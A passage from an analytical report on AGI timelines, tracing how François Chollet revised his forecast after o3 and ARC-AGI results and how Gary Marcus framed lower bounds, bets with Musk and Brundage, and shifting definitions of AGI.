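Chollet doesn't seem to have given a public date for AGI before 2024. He told Patel he had long been saying that scaling up deep learning would keep improving results but would not lead to AGI.

Chollet described an LLM as a memory that can blend what it has stored. Given a math problem, he said, it finds a suitable template and fills in the new numbers. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could do it for shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine. A system that had learned the general method could handle any shift.

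Patel pressed him several times on whether this was just a matter of degree, since bigger models seemed to pick up more general patterns and people also spend years drilling algebra. Chollet accepted that people memorize a lot, that reasoning needs memory to work with, and that LLMs generalize to some extent. But he claimed that people can also put together a new method on the spot when nothing they remember fits.

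Unlike most skeptics, he also said in advance what result would change his mind. He wanted to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to something truly new. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. When Patel asked whether a model that did so would put the field on track for AGI, he said "Quite possibly, yes", and added that he would want a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test puzzles.

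In the same interview he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because its success had led the big labs to stop publishing their best research and because LLMs had drawn attention and money away from other approaches.

### Test-time adaptation

A standard LLM in mid-2024 answered every new puzzle with the parameters fixed at the end of its training. A system with test-time adaptation adjusts itself, or searches for a solution, while it works on the problem.

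Chollet already had an example in June 2024. The researcher Jack Cole had reached 35% on ARC with a model of only 240 million parameters, tiny for the time. Cole first trained the model on millions of generated puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, he briefly trained a copy on that puzzle's example pairs and used that copy to answer. Chollet told Patel that without this per-puzzle training the score would be 1 or 2%.

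With search, the system instead writes many candidate rules, perhaps as short computer programs, and keeps one that produces the right outputs for the example pairs. The examples include the answers, so it can test each rule before applying one to the new input. Reasoning models do something looser, writing out long chains of steps and abandoning those that don't work.

Patel pointed out that many people who believed in scaling agreed that models needed something like this kind of adaptation, but thought it would be fairly easy to add to a large LLM. Chollet disagreed strongly: "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything." This was probably the most important disagreement in the interview for his timeline. If adaptation was the missing piece, how far off AGI was depended on how hard adaptation was to add.

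OpenAI announced o3 six months later. In the announcement, which Simon Willison (2024) quoted, Chollet reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles that most adults can solve in minutes. That run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. A version using 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%. If cost rose in proportion, the larger run cost at most about $1.7 million.

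Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase". He noted that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

The result came close to meeting the terms he had given Patel. The expensive version of o3 scored above 80%, well within the year he had been skeptical about, and the cheaper version scored slightly below. His condition about training was harder to judge, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training and are separate from the test puzzles, but they do show a model what kind of puzzle to expect.

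Chollet did not call o3 AGI, and he wrote that it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI hadn't published its method, but he guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning. If he was right, he had correctly identified what LLMs lacked but overestimated how long it would take to add it.

### From about 2034 to about 2030

In August 2025 Chollet spoke to Patel again and said that a year earlier he would have put AGI "ten years-ish" away, but now thought it was "five-ish". He changed his estimate because the models had gone from repeating stored patterns to showing some real ability to adapt.

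Converting both horizons to calendar dates gives:

old implied date = 2024 + 10 = 2034

new implied date = 2025 + 5 = 2030

real shift = 2030 − 2034 = −4 years

Chollet's estimate of the time until AGI fell by five years. One of those years had passed between the two estimates, and the other four reflect a change in his view. Both estimates are round numbers, so the true change could easily be two years or six. It is very unlikely to be zero, because he said he had changed his mind and explained why.

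The ten-year figure is the weak point because it relies on Chollet's memory of his earlier view. People sometimes remember their old views as more different from their new ones than they were, especially when describing a change of mind. But the June 2024 interview is consistent with a ten-year estimate. Chollet expected there to be more software engineers in five years, and he thought the key missing ability was very hard to build.

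Chollet gave both estimates himself, each as a rough single number, and used the same definition of AGI in both years. His change counts as an acknowledged update under the test this report applies to every speaker. It also brought him close to people who aren't considered skeptics, at the early end of the range that Hassabis gave four months later.

Early in 2026, Chollet said he expected AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s, at about the time the ARC Prize would be releasing ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. This date is the same as his previous estimate or slightly later. His forecast left less time until AGI only because some months had passed, and there is no sign that the models of late 2025 led him to move the date earlier.

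### What he did not concede

Some readers took the update as a defeat for Chollet's view of LLMs, but he never accepted that scaling up pretraining, an LLM's initial training on text, would be enough. In a 2025 talk, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he pointed out that GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models and still scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. People, he said, scored above 95%. (That is higher than the 85% he had given Patel for average people, so whether o3 had matched humans depends on which figure one uses.)

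He repeated the point later in 2025, writing in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of an invited talk, that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025).

GPT-4.5 is much larger than o3 but did far worse, which is good evidence for Chollet's view that size isn't what matters. But the people Patel was describing in 2024 also have a fair claim. They had said that adaptation would be fairly easy to add to a large pretrained model, and OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, about three months after its first. Reasoning models still start from pretraining, so the result doesn't show that scaling was a waste of time.

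Chollet's plan for AGI goes further than reasoning models. He thinks deep learning is good at one kind of abstraction, recognizing that things look or feel alike, but poor at another, seeing that two procedures have the same logical structure. According to The Decoder, he wants a system that works like a programmer. It would keep a growing library of reusable pieces of code. For each new problem, a neural network would suggest which pieces to try, and a search program would assemble them into a solution. Ndea is trying to build this system. LeCun's approach relies instead on learning a model of the physical world, mostly from video.

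Like LeCun, he therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that LLMs need something extra. Chollet has made the claim since 2019, several years before the company existed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the statement of September 2026

The ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with harder puzzles of the same kind, in which the solver has to combine several simple rules. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It puts the player in a small game without explaining the rules, controls or goal, so the player has to find them out by trying things. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the games leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols and draw only on core knowledge.

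The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Under the scoring at launch, a model that needed ten times as many actions as the human baseline got (1/10)², or 1%, for that level. Early scores therefore look very low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to notes published by ddxgz (2026). The notes also mention a common failure, in which a model correctly identified what one action did but drew the wrong general rule from it.

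Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, the common software setup that the foundation uses to compare companies. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a setup that lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next and condense long sessions. The Standard run cost $26,000 and the adapter run cost $19,000.

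OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the test, which is true only of its 99.9% adapter result. Many news reports compared that result with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard setup. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large jump in one generation.

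Chollet reacted that day, and a comment in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex reproduces his words. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he had predicted that a leading model would saturate it "in about a year", depending on how much companies targeted it. It took six months, so he said progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He thought the speed would surprise a lot of people.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported this as Chollet bringing forward his AGI forecast, and credited a report in The Decoder with a similar headline. But his quoted words are about a test score, and the article gives no new year for AGI. Chollet didn't say that AGI would now arrive in 2028, the date you get by halving the little over three years left until 2030. There's no reason to think that every remaining step will go as fast as the one that companies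 were deliberately working on.

In his September statement, Chollet acknowledged changing his view of how fast the models are improving, but it is unclear from his words whether he also changed his AGI date. He may well hold an earlier date now than he did in early 2026.

His surprise also depends on counting the adapter result. Astra had not saturated the test at 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, about eight months after the release, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. Even going by those later scores, models saturated the test sooner than he had predicted.

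### New tests and moving goalposts

Critics of the ARC Prize say that whenever AI passes a test, Chollet writes a harder one and still says AGI hasn't arrived. Several people in the intenex discussion said this after Astra, and one added that there would surely be an ARC-AGI-4. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent experts in general of moving the goalposts, and uses Gary Marcus as its example.

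The ARC Prize replies that passing a test was never supposed to prove AGI. *ARC-AGI-2 Overview With François Chollet* (2025), a summary of his talk at the launch of the second test, explains that the tests measure gradual progress and that a high score does not make a system an AGI. When o3 appeared, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new test is an attempt to find such tasks.

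The scores support this to a large extent. The table uses the ARC Prize figures for November 2026 alongside earlier ones.

| Test | Released | What the solver does | Early scores | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers one rule from example grids | GPT-3 0%, GPT-4o 5% | GPT-6.2 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combines several rules | GPT-4.5 0%, o3 1 to 2% | GPT-6.2 95.8% |
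| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Works out an unexplained game | GPT-5.5 0.43% | GPT-6.2 100% |

A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. A model this good at the puzzles should have done better on the games if the third test were just a harder version of the earlier ones, so the low score seems to reveal a real weakness.

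Chollet had also announced ARC-AGI-3 while o3 was scoring 1 or 2% on ARC-AGI-2, so he can't have planned it as a way to avoid conceding after models beat the second test. In his early 2026 estimate, he already assumed there would be a sixth and perhaps a seventh version before AGI.

A more serious problem with his standard is that it depends on how clever the test designers are. AI will seem to have reached AGI if they run out of ideas, and will seem not to have if they keep finding odd games it plays badly, regardless of what it can do in a laboratory or an office. The standard also gives the same people a say in both the test and whether AI has reached AGI.

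A commenter in the intenex discussion argued instead that the tests do find weaknesses, but a bigger LLM with more computing time usually removes them, so Chollet is wrong that the field needs new ideas. The commenter also claimed that an ordinary LLM with a suitable harness could score over 50% on ARC-AGI-3 from the first day. That figure comes from one anonymous comment and deserves little weight, but Astra's two scores do show that the harness makes a big difference. Companies don't publish how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new methods and how much from size.

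In June 2024 Chollet had asked to see models adapt to novelty and "pick up new skills efficiently", and some of what Astra did comes very close to that. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements in its own notation. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop said that the evidence was lacking. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organizers' reason is that small games with fixed rules leave out most of the open-ended complexity of the real world.

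Chollet has changed both his tests and his mind, so the charge that he changed only his tests is mostly wrong. He moved his AGI date by about four years after AI systems beat the first test, and he said publicly that he was surprised when they beat the third. He has kept the same definition of AGI since 2019, and a system could score 100% on his tests without meeting it.

The ARC Prize's release schedule allows a rough check of Chollet's date against his test numbers. The foundation released a new version in 2025 and another in 2026. At one a year, ARC-AGI-6 would come out in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030, which fits his estimate well. If each test now lasts six months and the foundation replaces them at that speed, the sixth version could arrive in 2027 or 2028, which would make it hard for him to keep both the date and the test numbers.

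### An old quotation in new articles

In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet republished Chollet's remark about OpenAI in an article that did not mention that Chollet had since halved his timeline. The article also said that no LLM had come close on ARC-AGI, although o3 had scored 87.5% on the original test nearly two years earlier. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the remark on 12 October in a list of reasons to think AGI is further off, but did note that it dated from 2024.

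The remark is even easier to mistake for a forecast because "five to ten years" happens to include both of his actual forecasts, the ten years he remembers expecting in 2024 and the five he gave in 2025.

The figure was probably never very exact. If AGI was ten years away in 2024 and OpenAI had delayed it by five to ten, then without OpenAI it would have arrived between 2024 and 2029. Chollet probably did not believe that AGI could have been finished by the time of the interview. His main reason for bringing his date forward was a model from OpenAI, the company he blamed for the delay.

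## Gary Marcus's lower bounds, bets and date ranges

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber in 2016. He argues that neural networks alone will not reach AGI and must be combined with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs follow explicit rules and store explicit facts. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI.

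Chollet gave two timelines and said he had moved from one to the other. Marcus has made many more dated predictions, but almost all of them are about when AGI will not arrive. In the table, quotation marks show Marcus's own words, and the other entries are summaries.

| Date | Venue | Claim | Kind of claim | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Rebooting AI*, a book with Ernest Davis | Current methods are untrustworthy, but better ones are possible | No date | None |
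| 2020 | *The Next Decade in AI* | Four steps toward more reliable AI | No date | None |
| August 2020 | Article on GPT-3, with Davis | Fluent, but a poor guide to the world | No date | None |
| March 2022 | *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* | LLMs will not lead to AGI | About the method | None |
| May 2022 | Open letter to Elon Musk | AI will not pass three of five tests in 2029 | Lower bound | After 2029 |
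| Early 2023 | Debate with Grady Booch | "quite possibly before the end of this century" | Loose estimate | By 2100 |
| April 2024 | Second letter to Musk | No AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Lower bound | After 2025 |
| June 2024 | Substack | "we will not see AGI by 2029" | Lower bound | After 2029 |
| December 2024 | Bet with Miles Brundage | AI will not do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Lower bound on the tasks | After 2027 |
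| Start of 2025 | Predictions for 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Lower bound | After 2025 |
| October 2025 | Substack | "AGI is not imminent" | Lower bound with no year | None |
| Around New Year 2026 | Predictions for 2026 | "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)" | Lower bound | After 2027 |
| 2026 | Bug Bash conference | Missing breakthroughs will take at least a decade (organizer's summary) | Lower bound | 2036 or later |
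| June 2026 | Substack | "We won't see AGI this decade"; agrees with Hassabis's five to ten years | Lower bound and a borrowed range | After 2029 or 2030; 2031 to 2036 |

Only the debate of early 2023 and the June 2026 post come near to saying when AGI will arrive.

### Criticism without dates, 2019 to early 2022

Marcus's early work was about what AI lacked. Singularity Weblog's *Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* introduces him as a skeptic about current approaches who is optimistic that people will eventually figure AGI out. *The Next Decade in AI* is a research program, not a forecast. It starts with neurosymbolic hybrids and goes on to large stores of knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. In April 2026 Marcus wrote that the first of these four steps had happened and that the other three would follow "in time".

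In August 2020, Marcus and Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 short questions about everyday situations and reported in MIT Technology Review that it often got them wrong. They did not say when a better system would come.

Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. In November 2023, he listed its main claims in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* He had written that scale was not everything and that nobody knew how to make a network work out the meaning of a whole from its parts. He had also written that LLMs would continue to hallucinate (make up false statements), that reliability and misinformation would stay unsolved for some time, and that LLMs would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm.

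The essay's title did Marcus a lot of harm. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and LeCun mocked it that spring, and GPT-4 came out a year later. Many people still read the essay as a forecast that AI would stop improving. Marcus has since written on X that he was arguing only that scaling up LLMs alone would not reach AGI, and that the essay was not about revenue or the upper limits of AI. His 2023 list supports him, although he also wrote there that deep learning "might be approaching a wall", which is easy to read as a prediction about the near future.

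### The offer to Elon Musk

On 30 May 2022 Musk wrote that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, according to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, published the next day, he defined AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg said he was happy with the definition.

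Marcus then turned the definition into five tests. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

- watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

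Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the tests. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three, because three separate systems would not be general.

Marcus stated his reasons more cautiously than his predictions. He expected AGI to need a whole set of new techniques, and wrote that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent them and get them out of the lab. He also argued that systems that learn from large amounts of data handle rare events badly because they see few examples of them, and cited a Tesla that had just driven into a parked jet. He thought this problem alone might keep AGI from arriving by 2029.

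If the stakes were even, as the offer suggests, betting against AGI by 2029 made sense for anyone who thought it less likely than not, whether their median date was 2031 or 2080.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that other experts had raised the pool to half a million dollars within days. Musk did not reply, so the 2022 terms never became a bet. He also did not respond in April 2024, when Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that no AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, an offer that an investor raised to $10 million. In a June 2024 note on *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Marcus said he stood by his prediction for 2029.

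### Looking for a range

Marcus does not seem to have published a median date of his own. The closest remarks are all imprecise, secondhand or taken from someone else.

His fullest statement comes from a written debate in early 2023 with Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM. Its title, *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, is Booch's view, which Marcus argued against. Marcus wrote that people would eventually reach AGI, "quite possibly before the end of this century". Booch thought it would take a few generations and took Marcus to mean "within a few decades". Marcus didn't correct him, but he went on defending the weaker claim that AGI would arrive by 2100.

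Marcus wrote that he would win the bet (the stake was a pizza) even if AGI needed seven more discoveries and researchers made one every ten years. That would take 70 years, until about 2093. He also argued that a field can move quickly once it drops a wrong idea. For years biologists thought that genes were made of protein. Oswald Avery showed in 1944 that they were made of DNA, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had invented a method for copying it, so most of modern genetics took just under 40 years to develop. Marcus thought AI was stuck on a wrong idea, LLMs, but expected a substantial fraction of researchers to be looking elsewhere within five years.

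None of these numbers is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Marcus gave the seven decades as a worst case that still suited his argument, and the 40 years as an example from another science. He also said that AGI would not arrive on one magic day, "January 27, 2062 or whatever", and that 2062 was plainly a joke.

VentureBeat's 2022 article *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* includes the remark that things "might change in fifty or even twenty years". The speaker seems to be Marcus, but he was advising companies to be realistic about investing in AI, so reading this as an AGI range of 2042 to 2072 would be a stretch.

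#### Siding with Hassabis

Marcus came closest to giving a date range in June 2026. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he compared two forecasts by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January Hassabis had said AGI was five to ten years away, which Marcus converted to 2031 to 2036. By late spring Hassabis was saying 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus wrote that he was "100%" with the more conservative January forecast, and that AGI would not come this decade.

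If this was his own range, it was much earlier than his previous "before the end of this century". He didn't call it a change, though, and he wrote the post to show that Hassabis had contradicted himself. He needed the near end of the range for that, and had little reason to consider whether 2036 was too early.

The other evidence from 2026 suggests he may well have thought so. The software company Antithesis summarizes an interview with him at its Bug Bash conference in *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026). Marcus listed the breakthroughs AGI still needs, including better world models and reasoning about time and space, and said these would take at least a decade. That puts AGI in 2036 at the earliest, the last year of the range he agreed with. The decade is Antithesis' paraphrase, so the contradiction may come partly from its wording.

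He was also using a harder definition than in 2022. The Hassabis definition, which Marcus said he shares, covers every cognitive ability that people have. It also requires physical skill, and the system must be able to come up with a theory like general relativity or invent a new style of art, as Picasso did. Marcus's 2022 definition asked for reliability and resourcefulness comparable to a person's. Both his definition and the kind of statement he made changed between 2023 and 2026, so it is unclear whether his date moved by the test used for every speaker.

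Longterm Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists his AGI estimate, dated 2023, as "2050+" with medium confidence. A range of 2040 to 2075 also circulates. No first-hand statement in the table supports either. The 2023 debate comes closest, and someone may have converted its remarks about decades into a specific year.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus did find an opponent at the end of 2024. Miles Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness, and left that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

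1. Follow a new mainstream movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Do much the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times quality, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
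6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays in the same way.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries in the same way.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

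If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months. They will consider whether a task was technically feasible at a reasonable cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI won't fail a task because nobody built a product for it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks because Brundage had followed robotics less closely. They later made the math task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers 20 papers that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, and the AI has to get all 20 right.

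#### What the odds imply

Brundage risks ten times as much as Marcus. Call the chance that AI does eight tasks p. Brundage breaks even on average when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

p = 20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%

The bet is therefore good for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of doing eight of the ten tasks within three years. Marcus comes out ahead on average if the chance that AI falls short is more than about 9%, so someone who thought Brundage was 85% likely to win should still have taken Marcus's side.

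So readers can infer a lot about Brundage's beliefs from the odds, but almost nothing about Marcus's. The two added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Each also pledged to give his own stake to charity whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. That means less is at risk than it seems, and even Brundage's 91% is a rough figure.

In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page shows a 96% chance that AI will achieve more than two of Marcus's "proposed AI achievements" before 2030. These seem to be the achievements listed in the bet he offered Musk, who ignored it. If so, forecasters expected Marcus to lose that bet had Musk accepted it.

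The two results are compatible because the bet with Brundage sets a much higher bar. Four of the five Musk tests reappear among its ten tasks, but AI has to pass eight of the ten instead of three of the five, and two years sooner. Marcus and Brundage also added Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. A system can miss only two tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of these three, which almost no human could do. If Marcus wins at the end of 2027, this will be good evidence against Brundage's confidence but weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2029.

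#### How it stands in late 2026

The bet has about a year left. Around the start of 2026, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, he put the number solved at "approximately zero".

That looks too low for some of the tasks, at least in spirit. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. This is close to the video-game task, although the games are small and simple. The programmer and author Martin Fowler writes in *November Inflection* (2026) that he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and that AI has written all his code since. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and said it seemed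 he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November is a much bigger result, but an Anthropic mathematician completed it with Claude, and the bet requires little or no human involvement.

Marcus remains the favorite because the tasks are strictly worded. "Reliably", "bug-free" and "without hallucinating any cases" leave little room for error, and few human programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug. A strict panel could find that AI fails the coding task in 2027 even if most programmers no longer write code themselves. A generous panel might pass AI on six or seven tasks, but to win, AI would still need to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery.

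### What Marcus granted and denied in 2026

In April 2026, Marcus published *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The title refers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he called "possibly game-changing". A few months earlier, he had written that agents had not proved reliable.

Marcus did not count this as a point against himself. Claude Code's leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component that matched patterns using ordinary IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. An LLM would have done the same job less predictably. Marcus concluded that Claude Code was neurosymbolic, that this, not scaling, had made it better, and that Anthropic had taken the direction he had recommended to the field for 25 years. In May, Marcus (2026) wrote on X that Claude Code's success was "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001", but added that it was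 still not AGI.

He reacted to GPT-6 Astra in the same way on the day it came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said it seemed to be a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it wrote down symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, an idea he had advocated for nearly a decade. He did not know how robust this ability was and called that the key question.

Marcus did not accept that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Marcus replied that success on ARC-AGI is not proof of AGI, despite the test's name, and that he expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived"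 three days later, Marcus complained that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports.

He had made the same argument at greater length in February. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, responded to an essay in Nature that claimed AGI was already here. They argued that a high score on well-known tasks is not evidence of general intelligence, and that people who announce AGI have weakened the term, for instance by equating it with doing most economically useful work. They saw no evidence that any system met the original definition, which required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

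This is a fair objection to Huang, who gave no definition. It is harder to use against Astra, because ARC-AGI-3 deliberately puts the player in an unfamiliar situation. That may be why Marcus's argument in September was about robustness and the real world.

#### Which bar does he use?

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus helped to write, defines AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, but in 2026 he pointed to the ten tasks of the Brundage bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. A reader commenting on the bet made a similar objection, saying that work worthy of a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel goes well beyond what AGI should require.

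Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out and long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent them to avoid conceding. They also agreed only that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of AGI, not that it was required.

Marcus has since been less clear about this point. In June he adopted the Hassabis definition, which requires a new Einstein or Mozart. His September post cited the ten tasks as evidence of how far machines still trail smart people, and gave Pulitzer-worthy novels as an example of what the smartest people can write. Requiring AGI to match the best human minds is a consistent position, but it isn't the definition Marcus offered to bet on in 2022, when three of his five tests were things that ordinary people do.

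### Did the field move toward him?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus described his view of near-term AGI as "once but no longer a minority view". Since 2023, he has pointed to others who have come to share it. That year he counted LeCun as one of the first big tech leaders to switch "from cheerleader to skeptic".

LeCun doesn't fit that description well. He mocked Marcus's essay in 2022, but he had already written in October 2020 that scaling up language models would not produce intelligent machines. The two disagreed about whether deep learning was the answer, and LeCun still thinks it is.

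Marcus made his strongest case in October 2025, in an essay that Daily Planet quotes. He argued that AGI was not imminent and that LLMs were "not the royal road" to it. He cited a June 2025 Apple paper in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of puzzles they could solve when small, and the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August. He also cited two prominent researchers, Richard Sutton, who had come to agree with criticisms of LLMs, and Andrej Karpathy, who had just said that AGI was about a decade away. In a Royal Society keynote the same month, Marcus focused on Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" had inspired many believers in scaling. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, reports that Sutton had written to Marcus, "You were never alone, Gary".

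These are real changes in what respected people were saying, and Marcus had said it first. Karpathy's estimate of a decade points to about 2035, inside the range that Marcus adopted from Hassabis. But people can agree that LLMs fall short and still disagree about the remedy. Sutton is known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, while Marcus wants a hybrid of neural networks and rules.

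The shift in opinion also didn't last as long as Marcus expected. At the turn of 2026, he predicted that AGI would not come in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Within about three months, Huang said that AGI was already here, by a modest definition, and Brockman said that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way there and would arrive within a couple of years. Hassabis was also moving his date earlier.

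#### The claim about neurosymbolic AI

Marcus already supported the idea of a hybrid in 2018, when he called deep learning "one tool among many", a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. Critics who say he used to reject deep learning altogether are mistaken.

Marcus's critics have a stronger case when they say he has defined "neurosymbolic" so broadly that he can hardly lose. Almost every computer program consists of IF-THEN rules, so by the standard he applied to Claude Code, any LLM running inside ordinary software would qualify. A reader defending Marcus commented under the April post that even GPT-3 had a filter that matched strings of text. But if GPT-3 was already partly symbolic in 2020, it is hard to see why he regarded it as the wrong approach.

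Claude Code had been on the market for months when AI coding suddenly got much better in November 2025. Fowler credits the combination of the program and a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and quotes Willison's explanation that the models had improved just enough to cross "an invisible capability line". Marcus wrote that Claude Code is not better because of scaling, but he had no comparison of the same software with a weaker and a stronger model. Both the symbolic code and the better model were probably necessary for the result.

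A study from Tufts University, which Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, is better evidence because it compares the two approaches directly. The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack from one peg to another without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. On a four-block version it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used far less energy. But the Tower of Hanoi has a simple known algorithm, which makes it ideal for a symbolic planner, so the result doesn't show that hybrids would do better at open-ended work.

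Astra's notes give some support to both sides. They use explicit symbols, which Marcus had always said an intelligent system needs. But Astra wrote the notes itself, which fits the view among believers in scaling that a large enough network would learn whatever it needs. It is unclear how much OpenAI's training pushed Astra toward writing such notes.

Marcus's narrower claim from 2022, that making LLMs bigger would not be enough, has held up well, as GPT-4.5's poor score on Chollet's puzzles suggests. But o3 scored much higher because OpenAI trained it to reason at length, a method that is still deep learning.

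#### Do his bounds move forward every year?

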